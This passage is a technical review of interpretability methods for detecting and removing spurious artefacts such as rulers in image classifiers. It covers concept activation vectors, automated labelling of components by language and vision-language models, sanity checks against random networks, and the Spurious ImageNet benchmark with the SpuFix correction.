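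*Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the singular vectors themselves to find unusual images. An image counts as an outlier if its coefficients fall far outside the usual range. Examples include drawings, blurred pictures and photographs with several objects. But the method flagged 22 per cent of 1,000 new images, which is a lot to inspect. The network's accuracy was 73 per cent on the flagged images and 78 per cent on the rest, a small difference that could be due to chance.

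### From a few pictures to a detector

Once one component has turned up some pictures of a ruler, the analyst no longer needs a component that represents rulers well. Those pictures can serve as labelled examples for a CAV. Pahde and colleagues describe a loop for this:

1. Label a small set of images that contain the artefact, for example from the top-activating examples of a promising component or from an outlying group.
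2. Fit a CAV that separates their activations from those of the other images.
3. Score the remaining images by multiplying their activations by the CAV, and sort them.
4. Look at the highest-scoring images that have no artefact label, and correct the labels.
5. Fit the CAV again, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

At two seconds each, looking through all 25,331 photographs in ISIC 2019 would take 14 hours, whereas five rounds of 100 photographs would take 17 minutes.

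To find out how well CAVs sort images, Pahde and colleagues measured average precision. At each position in the ranking where an image with the artefact appears, one calculates what share of the images so far contain the artefact, and then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores about the artefact's prevalence. The results after the third of the four blocks of a ResNet50 were:

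| Artefact | CAV | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black microscope border, added artificially | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp, added artificially | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Increased brightness, added artificially | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The gap looks much smaller in AUROC, the more common measure. For rulers, the CAV scored 1.00 and the best neuron 0.99. But if 1 per cent of the clean images in ISIC 2019 score higher than a typical ruler image, that is about 250 clean images, roughly the number of annotated ruler images. An annotator working down the ranking would then see about one clean image for every ruler image.

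These CAVs used all the existing artefact labels, so the scores show what the loop might eventually reach rather than what it achieves from ten examples. However, some of the supposed errors were correct. The highest-scoring images without a ruler label did contain rulers, which the annotators had missed. The same happened with pacemakers and barely visible ink.

The choice of layer also matters. In another network, VGG16, average precision for pacemakers rose from 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.87 at the tenth. A single neuron sometimes does better than a CAV. After the last block of the ResNet50, the best neuron for pacemakers scored 0.95 and the CAV scored 0.77.

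The loop can also miss the same kinds of image as the component that started it. If the first examples all show rulers with black ticks, transparent rulers may score too low for anyone to see them. The analyst may notice them by looking at some random images in each round as well as the highest-scoring ones. Checking the starting examples one by one also helps, because step 4 adds missing labels but does not remove wrong ones.

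### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

A classifier's weights are a filter for detecting the ruler, so they may not match the direction in which a ruler changes the activations. The Pattern-CAV estimates that direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues show that noise and differences in scale can make the two differ greatly.

Suppose a ruler raises neuron 1 by one unit and does not affect neuron 2, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both neurons also contain noise, some of it shared, so when one is too high, the other tends to be too. If each neuron's noise has a variance of 2 and the covariance between them is 1, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). The negative weight on neuron 2 helps by cancelling some of the shared noise, but it also turns the vector 27 degrees away from the ruler's direction. The Pattern-CAV compares the average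 activations with and without a ruler and gets (1, 0), because the noise averages out.

Differences in scale can make this much worse. If neuron 1's activations were 1,000 times larger, the classifier would need a weight a thousandth as large, and its vector would become (0.002, −1), almost at right angles to the ruler's direction. The Pattern-CAV would be (1,000, 0), which still points the right way. Rescaling the neurons before fitting a classifier reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues found that Pattern-CAVs were still closer to the true direction.

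The difference can change the result of a TCAV test. If a network's melanoma score equals the activation of neuron 2, rulers have no influence on the score because they do not change that neuron. The Pattern-CAV correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The classifier's vector (2, −1) gives −1 for every image, which would wrongly suggest that rulers consistently make the network less likely to diagnose melanoma.

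The classifier's weights remain the better choice for sorting images in the loop, and the same labels can then produce a Pattern-CAV for a TCAV test. According to Pahde and colleagues, the Pattern-CAV works better when examples are few or mislabelled, and has no settings to tune.

### When to skip factorisation

An analyst who already suspects that the network responds to rulers, and can find pictures of them, has little reason to factorise the activations. Wu and colleagues found that directions fitted to labelled examples detected concepts much better than PCA or sparse autoencoder features. Pahde and colleagues report that Pattern-CAVs also matched the true directions more closely than unsupervised directions. The advantage should be greatest for rare artefacts. PCA may give no component to an artefact that appears in only 1 per cent of the images, but the analyst can fit a CAV to equal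 numbers of images with and without it.

If there are too few real examples, photographs with a pasted ruler can be used to find the direction, just as they can be used to estimate the artefact's variance. Nothing else in the photograph changes, so the suspicious lesions that often accompany rulers cannot distort the result. However, the network may respond differently to a pasted ruler than to a real one.

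Factorisation is still needed to find artefacts that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't have to isolate them. A component that mixes rulers with large, irregular lesions would be a bad direction to subtract, but its top-activating examples would include many images with rulers. The analyst can label those images and compare them with images of similar lesions without a ruler, so that the new direction separates rulers from lesions.

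## Having a language or vision-language model write the labels

Finding artefacts that nobody suspects still requires naming components, and a large dictionary has too many to name by hand. Researchers increasingly give the job to another AI model, which usually receives the same top-activating examples as a human labeller and returns a word or a sentence. A language model labels components from text passages, while a vision-language model works from images and either picks a label from a list or writes one. The labels are quick and cheap to produce, but many are wrong, and the usual ways of scoring them miss some of the errors.

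### Describing passages and testing the description

Shafran and colleagues label their semi-NMF components as follows:

1. Take the tokens with the largest coefficients for a component, along with the words around them.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, what connects the tokens. The instructions are to ignore examples with much smaller coefficients, to prefer the simplest connection, and to consider the surrounding words only if the tokens themselves have nothing in common.
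3. Have a language model write ten sentences from the description alone, five that express the concept and five on unrelated topics.
4. Run the sentences through the network under study. For each one, record the highest cosine between the component's direction and the activations of any token.
5. Average these values for each group of five and compare the averages.

score = log(average with the concept / average without it)

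If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means the component responds equally to both groups, so the label has no predictive value.

Shafran and colleagues tested components from several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with k set to 100, 200, 300 and 400. More than 75 per cent of the components had positive scores. That is a lenient standard, because a worthless label would get a positive score about half the time by chance, so 75 per cent of the scores would be positive even if only half the labels were informative. The average scores are more convincing. In Llama they were 3.0 in the first layer, 0.8 in a middle layer and 0.5 in the last, which correspond to typical ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6 if the logarithm is natural.

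Larger values of k generally gave better scores, but they gave worse scores in one middle layer of Gemma, perhaps because k exceeded the number of meaningful concepts there.

The test is poor at catching labels that are too broad, because the neutral sentences are always about something unrelated. Suppose a component responds only to rulers and gets the label "measuring instruments". At least one of the five sentences about measuring instruments will probably mention a ruler, and none of the sentences about, say, cooking will, so the label passes. Sentences about thermometers and kitchen scales would make a harder test.

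The semi-NMF components scored about as well as or better than features from large public SAEs. But a different system labelled the public SAEs' features, so part of any difference may come from the labels. The components also scored better than SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same text, but that text was only 200 sentences long, and Shafran and colleagues found it difficult to train SAEs on so little.

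### Does the component produce what its label describes?

In a second experiment, Shafran and colleagues tested whether adding a component to the model's activations makes the model write about the labelled concept. They had the model continue the opening "I think that" while they added the component at seven strengths, in both the positive and the negative direction. They generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, and on the same scale for fluency. For each component, the researchers kept the best result over all strengths and directions.

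Semi-NMF components steered the model better than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. A language model wrote these sentences, 72 with each concept and 72 without it. The effects were small in absolute terms. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency averaged 0.45 out of 2 at the best layer tested and 0.10 at the first.

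For the later layers, Shafran and colleagues instead calculated which output tokens each direction makes more or less likely, and had the language model describe those tokens. This makes the steering test partly circular, because a component that promotes the words "Monday" and "Tuesday" gets a label about weekdays and then passes by producing weekdays. Directions from all the methods were labelled this way, but the circularity probably helped difference-in-means less, because its directions came from sentences about a concept that another method had found.

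Language models wrote the 200 sentences used to build the activation matrix, the labels and the test sentences, and they also assigned the steering scores. If a language model fails to recognise a pattern at one stage, it may miss it at the others too. Shafran and colleagues compared the steering scores with human judgements on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen the same labels.

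One of their experiments needs no judge, because the predictions that follow from a label can be checked directly in the model's output. In a larger version of GPT-2, they identified neurons shared by the components for all seven days of the week, and neurons found in only one day's component. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's raw scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score more than any other day's, and lowered the scores for most of the others.

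### Matching pictures with a list of words

For images, the simplest approach uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns text into a vector, so that the vectors for a picture and a suitable caption point in similar directions. The cosine between the two vectors measures how well any word fits any picture.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels a neuron by using CLIP to score how well each word in a vocabulary fits each image in a collection. It then records the neuron's activation for each image and chooses the word whose scores across the images best match those activations. The same method works for a component, with its coefficients in place of the activations.

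Suppose four photographs have ruler coefficients of 0, 0, 1 and 1. CLIP's scores for "ruler" are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, while its score for "skin" is 0.3 every time. "Skin" fits each photograph at least as well as "ruler", but only "ruler" follows the coefficients. Oikarinen and Weng found that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare the two lists, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure is a refinement of

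log p(word | strongly activating images) − λ log p(word)

The second term penalises words to which CLIP assigns a high probability for any image, such as "skin" in a dermatology collection. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

Labelling all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes. The descriptions were a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

The vocabulary has a large effect on the labels. Oikarinen and Weng measured this on the neurons of the output layer, whose correct labels are the names of the classes. The average text similarity between the chosen labels and the class names, with a maximum of 1, was 0.42 with a vocabulary of 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with a list of the class names themselves. Changing the images to a collection of small photographs of other subjects, while keeping the 20,000 words, lowered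 the average from 0.53 to 0.37.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) label each neuron using its top-activating examples instead of the whole collection. They crop each example to the part that matters to the neuron, convert the crops into CLIP vectors and average them. About 30 examples per neuron were enough for a stable average. The neuron gets the word whose CLIP vector has the highest cosine similarity to this average, but stays unlabelled if no word scores higher than an empty caption. The experiments use neurons, but Dreyer and colleagues note that the method also applies to factorised activations.

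An analyst can also start from a word, such as "ruler", and rank all the components by how well they match it. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to examine a melanoma classifier, and found neurons for a measurement scale, blue band-aids and reddened skin. In total, they marked 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer as artefacts.

Both methods compare words with images rather than with the component's direction, because a direction in a skin-lesion classifier, for example, has no meaning in CLIP's space, where the words are. Comparing a direction with text requires either that the network under study be a model like CLIP or that a translation be learned between the network's space and CLIP's.

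### Components with several meanings

Averaging the examples causes trouble when a component has two meanings. If half its top examples show rulers and half show body hair, the average may match neither word well. Dreyer and colleagues therefore split the examples into two clusters and compute

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine between the two clusters' averages

Two clusters of rulers would give a value near 0, and unrelated clusters would give a much higher one. Another measure, clarity, is the average cosine between all pairs of examples. In studies with more than 218 participants, these measures and a related one for similarity between neurons correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. An analyst can use them to pick out components that need a human labeller. For PCA, the two ends of each component need separate labels.

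### Telling the labeller what the component ignores

Top-activating examples often share more than the concept that activates the component. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. To avoid such errors, the method pairs each top-activating image with a contrast image, the one that CLIP rates most similar among those that activate the neuron less than average. A multimodal model is then shown both sets and asked what appears in the first but not in the second.

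This produced 529 different labels for 200 SAE features (three labels per feature), compared with 390 when the model saw only the top-activating images. The labels also predicted the features' activations better for all but one of the multimodal models tested.

The contrast images can also improve the choice of label from a vocabulary. If x is the CLIP vector of a top-activating image and y that of its contrast image, both of length 1, Bouanani and colleagues replace x with

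x − γ(x · y)y

This removes some or all of what the two images have in common, depending on γ, which lies between 0 and 1. In a simplified two-dimensional CLIP space, "ruler" is (1, 0) and "lesion" is (0, 1). A photograph of a lesion with a ruler has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so "lesion" fits it best. The contrast image shows a lesion alone, (0, 1). With γ = 1, the subtraction gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and "ruler" becomes the best label.

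To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and measured the neuron's average activation on them as a share of its maximum on real images. For a ResNet-50 and an ordinary vocabulary, the averages were 34 per cent for their method, 31 for CLIP-Dissect and 28 for SemanticLens. Adding the multimodal model's contrastive labels to the vocabulary raised these to 41, 39 and 34 per cent, so improving the candidate labels helped about as much as improving the method of choosing among them.

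The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrast images showed other animals in similar surroundings. With γ = 1, the subtraction removed most of the animal content, and the method chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) combines description and testing in a loop, though it studies visual neurons in monkeys rather than an artificial network. Gemini 3.0 Pro described what was in the 15 images that activated a neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. An image generator then drew new pictures from these descriptions, and a computer model of the neurons predicted their responses. For more than 96 per cent of the neurons, the predicted response to the new pictures was above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. The same loop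 could test a component's label if a generator can draw the concept reliably, but Bouanani and colleagues, for example, had no suitable generator for skin lesions.

*Through the LENS* (2026) automatically labels the components of mixtures of factor analysers, which are related to PCA and combine regions with local directions. A small multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives text snippets and image crops with a score for each, and returns one description. Its instructions require the best summary it can infer, even if the examples look like noise. A component with no clear meaning therefore gets a label that looks like any other, so it is better to let the model answer "no clear pattern".

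### When the vocabulary lacks the artefact

A general vocabulary may not contain "dermoscopic gel bubble", and a list of diagnoses does not contain "ruler". Bouanani and colleagues began their skin-lesion experiment with only the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019. The multimodal models from their earlier experiments tended to suggest generic, non-medical labels, so they used GPT-5.2 to extend the list. They then measured the correlation between each feature's activations and how well its label fitted the images, according to a separate model for dermatology:

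| Method | Diagnoses only | With GPT-5.2 labels | With GPT-5.2 labels from contrast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The best correlation, 0.25, is still weak, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.02. The correlations may be weak partly because the scoring model also has to recognise the concept. Full subtraction worked poorly here because skin photographs are so similar. The top-activating images and their contrast images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and removing what such a pair shares leaves a vector only 28 per cent as long as the original.

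Adding specialist terms would improve the list. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) combines the 20,000 most common English words with lists of dermatological and other domain-specific concepts. A vision-language model marks which images show each concept, and the method computes a concept activation vector for each one from those images, without using components. To label the components of a skin-lesion classifier, one could add the seven kinds of artefact in DermArtifactDB to the list, though a slight colour shift from a particular scanner would still be hard to put into words.

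Components that match no label on the list are worth examining first. When Dreyer and colleagues studied how an image classifier recognises an ox, some of the relevant neurons fitted none of the expected labels. Three of these responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. These features were spurious, and an analyst who read only the successful labels would have missed them.

An analyst can label components without a language model if the data are already annotated. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this for 12 semi-NMF components in each layer of a model that controls robots. It uses regression to measure how much of the variation in each component's coefficients is explained by the scene, by the target object, and by both together. Suppose that ruler annotations explain 30 per cent of the variation in a component, diagnoses explain 35 per cent, and both together explain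 40 per cent. It would be premature to label that component "ruler", because rulers explain only 5 percentage points that diagnoses do not, and the other 25 could be due to either.

### A language model in place of the user

Even an accurate label may not help anyone understand the network. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures whether explanations help, using a language model in place of a human participant. The language model reads a description of a text-classification task and an explanation of which concepts matter for each class. In most versions it also sees some texts with the classifier's decisions. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts, which come without explanations.

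With GPT-4o-mini as the user, the overall ranking was:

1. NMF
2. SAEs and independent component analysis, tied
4. Individual neurons, with no factorisation
5. No explanation at all
6. PCA
7. SVD

The ranking combines results from four datasets and five classifiers, with between 3 and 500 components. NMF could run only on the two classifiers that had been fine-tuned by the experimenters to produce non-negative activations. The experimenters suspect that a more recent SAE would have done better. The experiment had 24,560 settings and cost about $7, far less than a study of that size with people would cost.

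NMF also ranked first with two Gemini models when Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. In that smaller comparison, PCA scored slightly above no explanation with all three language models, so the finding that PCA is worse than no explanation is less certain than the finding that NMF ranks first.

The explanations helped only when the experimenters replaced the class names with codes such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have solved the task itself and ignored the concepts. Poché and colleagues did not measure agreement with people, and acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. People in Zhang and colleagues' study understood NMF components better than PCA components, but they were matching images.

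ConSim also compared two ways of presenting a component. One listed the five words that activated it most, plus the five that activated it least if the component could take negative values. The other used labels that o1, a stronger language model, had written in advance with example sentences, and gave each component the label whose sentence activated it most. The word lists worked better overall. The labels were chosen from a prepared set rather than written from the component's own examples, but the result is still a good reason to keep the examples next to the label.

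### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether high label scores show that a network has learned the concepts. They trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were marked in the right places.

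The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. Many features responded to only one or a few distinct tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Such a feature reflects a regularity in the text that is preserved in the activations of a random network. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts.

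In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The comparison is less damning for the version whose directions could move, because they could still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that it did not resemble at first.

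Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though they explained 71 per cent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which suggests that SAEs may miss a rare artefact.

Neither study tested PCA or NMF, but the same control is easy to run with either method. An analyst can pass the skin photographs through a copy of the classifier with random weights, then factorise the activations and label the components in the same way. If "dark border" appears again, the label may be right, but it reflects the photographs more than what the classifier has learned.

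### The labour that remains

A person would need ten hours to name the 200 components of the earlier skin-lesion classifier. A model can draft all 200 labels in minutes. If 65.5 per cent are good, as in the CLIP-Dissect check, 69 are not, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so a person has to check them all. Comparing each label with its pictures for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes, and renaming the 69 at three minutes each takes about three and a half hours. The total is about five hours, half the time needed to name every component by hand. The share of good labels could well be lower for medical images.

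An analyst can audit the labels more selectively. Suppose that 15 components get artefact labels, 50 get no confident label, and 135 get labels that sound legitimate. Studying the first 65 carefully takes three and a quarter hours. The analyst might then spend an hour examining 20 of the other 135 and, if all 20 labels are correct, accept the rest. But even if 17 of the 135 labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Looking at each of the 135 for 30 seconds takes only slightly longer than an hour, and the analyst could notice, for example, that a component labelled "irregular border" actually shows a ruler.

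The time saved depends mostly on the size of the dictionary. For 25 components, drafting the labels automatically saves little more than half an hour, and setting up the system could easily take that long. For an SAE with 1,024 features, naming everything by hand takes 51 hours, while checking each draft label for 30 seconds takes eight and a half hours, plus the time to correct the bad ones.

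## Testing whether a labelled component is the artefact

A component labelled "ruler" might respond to the large lesions that clinicians tend to measure, or it might respond to rulers but have no effect on the diagnosis. The pictures that suggested the label cannot rule out either possibility. If some images have annotations, the easiest test is to compare them with the component's activations. Photographs that show the artefact without a lesion give stronger evidence, as do experiments that change the component inside the network.

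### Comparing coefficients with annotations

The analyst encodes annotated images with the dictionary and checks whether the component's coefficients are larger for images with rulers. These images should not have been used to fit or label the component.

When the artefact is rare, a component can have a high AUROC even if many of its activations are false alarms, but the false alarms lower its correlation with the annotations. Suppose a component is active in 90 per cent of images with a ruler and 1 per cent of images without one. Its AUROC is about 0.95 however common rulers are. Its correlation with the annotations is 0.89 if half the images contain a ruler, but 0.65 if only 1 per cent do.

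Both measures can also give a good score to the wrong component. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 melanoma images and 50 of 1,000 benign images contain a ruler, and that a component is active in every melanoma image and no others. The component does not respond to rulers, but its AUROC for them is 0.67 because most of the ruler images show melanomas. When calculated separately for each diagnosis, the AUROC is 0.5, which shows that the component does not detect rulers. Comparing lesions of similar size would also help to rule out "large lesion" as the correct label.

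### Comparing directions

A component can detect an artefact well without pointing in the direction in which the artefact changes the activations. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with CAVs for 40 attributes of faces. Attributes that often occur together had similar CAVs. Adjusting the CAVs with a penalty for overlap made them almost orthogonal but changed the average AUROC little. AUROC therefore cannot show whether a direction isolates one concept or mixes it with others that often occur with it.

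The analyst can check the component's direction by calculating its cosine with a supervised direction, which should be a Pattern-CAV if the component is a column of an NMF dictionary. A better reference is the average change in activations when the analyst pastes the artefact into photographs. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) used that reference for three artificial artefacts in VGG-16. Pattern-CAVs had cosines above 0.9 with the average change, compared with below 0.6 for CAVs from ordinary classifiers. Heat maps from both kinds of CAV highlighted the right features, so a convincing heat map is weak evidence that a direction is correct.

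Cosines with the change in a single image are usually lower, because the same artefact affects images differently. For instance, a black timestamp hardly changes a dark image. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added light reflections to skin-lesion photographs and averaged the cosines over individual images. A Pattern-CAV had an average cosine of 0.62 when they fitted it to pairs of images with and without the added reflection, and 0.47 when they fitted it to ordinary images from the dataset.

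An unsupervised component is unlikely to do better than these supervised directions, so a cosine of 0.5 may be a good result. NMF directions also tend to overlap, so the analyst should check whether the suspected component has a clearly higher cosine than the others.

### Does the dictionary cover known concepts?

If many concepts have annotations, an analyst can test the dictionary as a whole. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that score a list of human-chosen concepts and then predict the class from those scores. These models therefore provide a supervised direction for each concept.

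A dictionary's concept cone contains every vector that one can make by adding its directions in non-negative amounts. For each supervised direction s, Rocchi and colleagues look for the closest vector in the cone that uses few components:

minimise ‖s − Vα‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …), with no negative α

Coverage is the total squared length of the dictionary's approximations to the supervised directions, divided by the total squared length of the directions themselves. It is close to 1 if the dictionary can reproduce nearly all of those directions.

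In the earlier three-neuron example, the dictionary contains lesion texture, (2, 1, 0), and a ruler, (0, 1, 2). The direction (2, 2, 2) is their sum, so its coverage is 1 if we ignore the λ term. Subtracting the average image without a ruler from the average image with one gave the direction (−2, 0, 2), which is outside the cone. The closest vector in the cone is (0, 0.8, 1.6), so the coverage is 3.2/8 = 0.4. The dictionary contains the correct ruler, so the low coverage here comes from a flaw in the supervised direction.

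Rocchi and colleagues tested their measures by comparing trained SAEs with untrained ones whose directions were random. On ImageNet they obtained:

| Measure | ResNet-50, trained | ResNet-50, random | DINOv2, trained | DINOv2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Predictability of the supervised scores (R²) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Agreement on the most active concepts (F1) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
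| Average alignment | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

R² measures how well a linear model predicts the supervised concept scores from the SAE's coefficients. F1 compares the 20 most active concepts in each image. Alignment averages two correlations, one between directions and one between coefficients, after matching each SAE feature to its most similar concept.

The random dictionaries had much higher coverage, probably because random directions are spread so widely that their sums can reach most of the space. Coverage is therefore not useful on its own, and Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading all the measures together. The trained SAEs correctly scored better on the other measures, but an F1 of about 0.15 still means little agreement on which concepts are active in a particular image. On a collection of bird photographs, even the random dictionary for ResNet-50 had an R² of 0.85, compared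 with 0.96 for the trained one.

No type of SAE was best on every measure. Using about twice as many features as neurons was a reasonable compromise, since larger dictionaries added little coverage and matched individual concepts less closely. These averages don't show whether a dictionary has captured a particular artefact. A dictionary could reproduce 99 of 100 concepts and miss the ruler, so an auditor needs the result for the ruler specifically.

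### Showing the artefact without the object

Without annotations, an analyst can look for photographs that contain the artefact but not the object it usually accompanies, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected such photographs for 100 of the spurious features they had found by labelling principal components. They ranked the pictures in OpenImages by how strongly each expressed a component, and kept 75 per feature. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the feature and not the class, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 7,500 images.

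Its score for a class is an AUROC, the probability that a real image of the class receives a higher predicted probability for that class than an image with only the spurious feature. Suppose that two hummingbird photographs receive probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "hummingbird", and two feeder photographs receive 0.7 and 0.2. The hummingbird photograph has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. The overall score is the average over all 100 classes.

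A high score does not guarantee correct predictions. If the network gave every hummingbird a probability of 0.99 and every empty feeder 0.95, the score would be a perfect 1, but the network would classify every empty feeder as a hummingbird. The share of wrong predictions is therefore worth reporting too.

Neuhaus and colleagues found the features in an adversarially robust ResNet50, which scored 0.630. Ordinary networks trained on the same 1,000 classes also relied on these features, which suggests that the training data is mostly responsible. A ViT-B network scored 0.850 when trained only on those classes and 0.917 when pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, such as bird feeders.

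The test set is itself biased, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose images that fooled particular classifiers. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* warns that tests built around networks trained on ImageNet may miss the spurious features that models trained on other data, such as CLIP, rely on.

Generated images can supplement the photographs. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) produced 75 images for each of several classes. For every class except "flagpole", these misled four classifiers more often than the photographs did. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) uses generated images that show one class together with an artefact associated with another. This is a harder test because the artefact has to outweigh a real object.

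More recent work has tested models that answer questions about images. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used Spurious ImageNet to test how often such models report an object that is not there:

| Model | Spurious feature present | Spurious feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.1% |

Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the image first reduced its error rate when the feature was present to 4.0 per cent, but telling it to avoid misleading background details increased the rate to 16.4 per cent. No instruction removed the gap in any of the models. We cannot compare these rates directly with those of classifiers, which must choose one of 1,000 classes and cannot answer "no".

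Hosseini and colleagues also searched for new spurious features of the same 100 classes in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, wrongly reported the object in 18.8 per cent of images with the feature and 1.9 per cent of images without it. For each class they used the feature with the largest gap, so these figures describe the worst cases they found.

The equivalent test for a skin-lesion classifier uses photographs of healthy skin with a ruler in the frame. A classifier with only eight possible outputs, all of them diagnoses, will assign one even to healthy skin, so a prediction of melanoma would prove little by itself. The analyst should compare the classifier's output for each photograph with its output for the same skin without the ruler.

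### Removing the component's contribution

Photographs of the artefact can show that a network responds to it, but not that a particular component is responsible. To test that, the analyst has to intervene on the component. SpuFix, the method that Neuhaus and colleagues use, subtracts the spurious components' contributions from the logit of the class, but only where they are positive:

new logit = logit − sum of the positive spurious contributions

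In the earlier example with two components, the contributions were 4.2 and −0.2. If the component contributing 4.2 is spurious, removing it lowers the logit from 4 above the class average to 0.2 below it. SpuFix does not change negative contributions because a component's negative end may have a different meaning. The method needs no retraining and no further labels.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious ImageNet score before | Score after |
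|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on the larger ImageNet | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

For the robust ResNet50, SpuFix closed 36 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of the lost accuracy as a good sign, because cropping had removed the object from some test images of classes such as "puck", and the network had classified these correctly only because of the surroundings.

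The other networks have different neurons, so SpuFix must first find a matching direction in each. To transfer the feeder component, it passes every hummingbird training image through both networks. It takes the new network's activations, multiplied by its weights for "hummingbird", and subtracts the class average. It then multiplies the result for each image by the feeder component's contribution in the original network, adds up the results and scales the total to length 1:

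b ∝ Σ (new network's centred, weighted activations) × (original component's contribution)

The result is the direction that varies most closely with the feeder component. The formula is the same as Pattern-CAV's, with the component's contribution in place of a label. The matched directions may overlap, so SpuFix calculates their coefficients together before removing the positive contributions.

After the transfer, SpuFix closed between 7 and 21 per cent of the gap in the other four networks in the table. The gains may be smaller because a matched direction captures only what the two networks represent in common. The direction may also include anything that tends to appear with feeders in the training images.

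Spurious ImageNet may be a favourable test for SpuFix, because the components that SpuFix removes also helped to select the images. An analyst who follows the same procedure should therefore also test the edit on images from another source, such as a text search.

### A successful edit with the wrong label

An intervention shows that a direction affects the network's output, but not that its label is correct. The component labelled as bird feeders also responded to red flowers, and removing it would have the same effect whatever its label.

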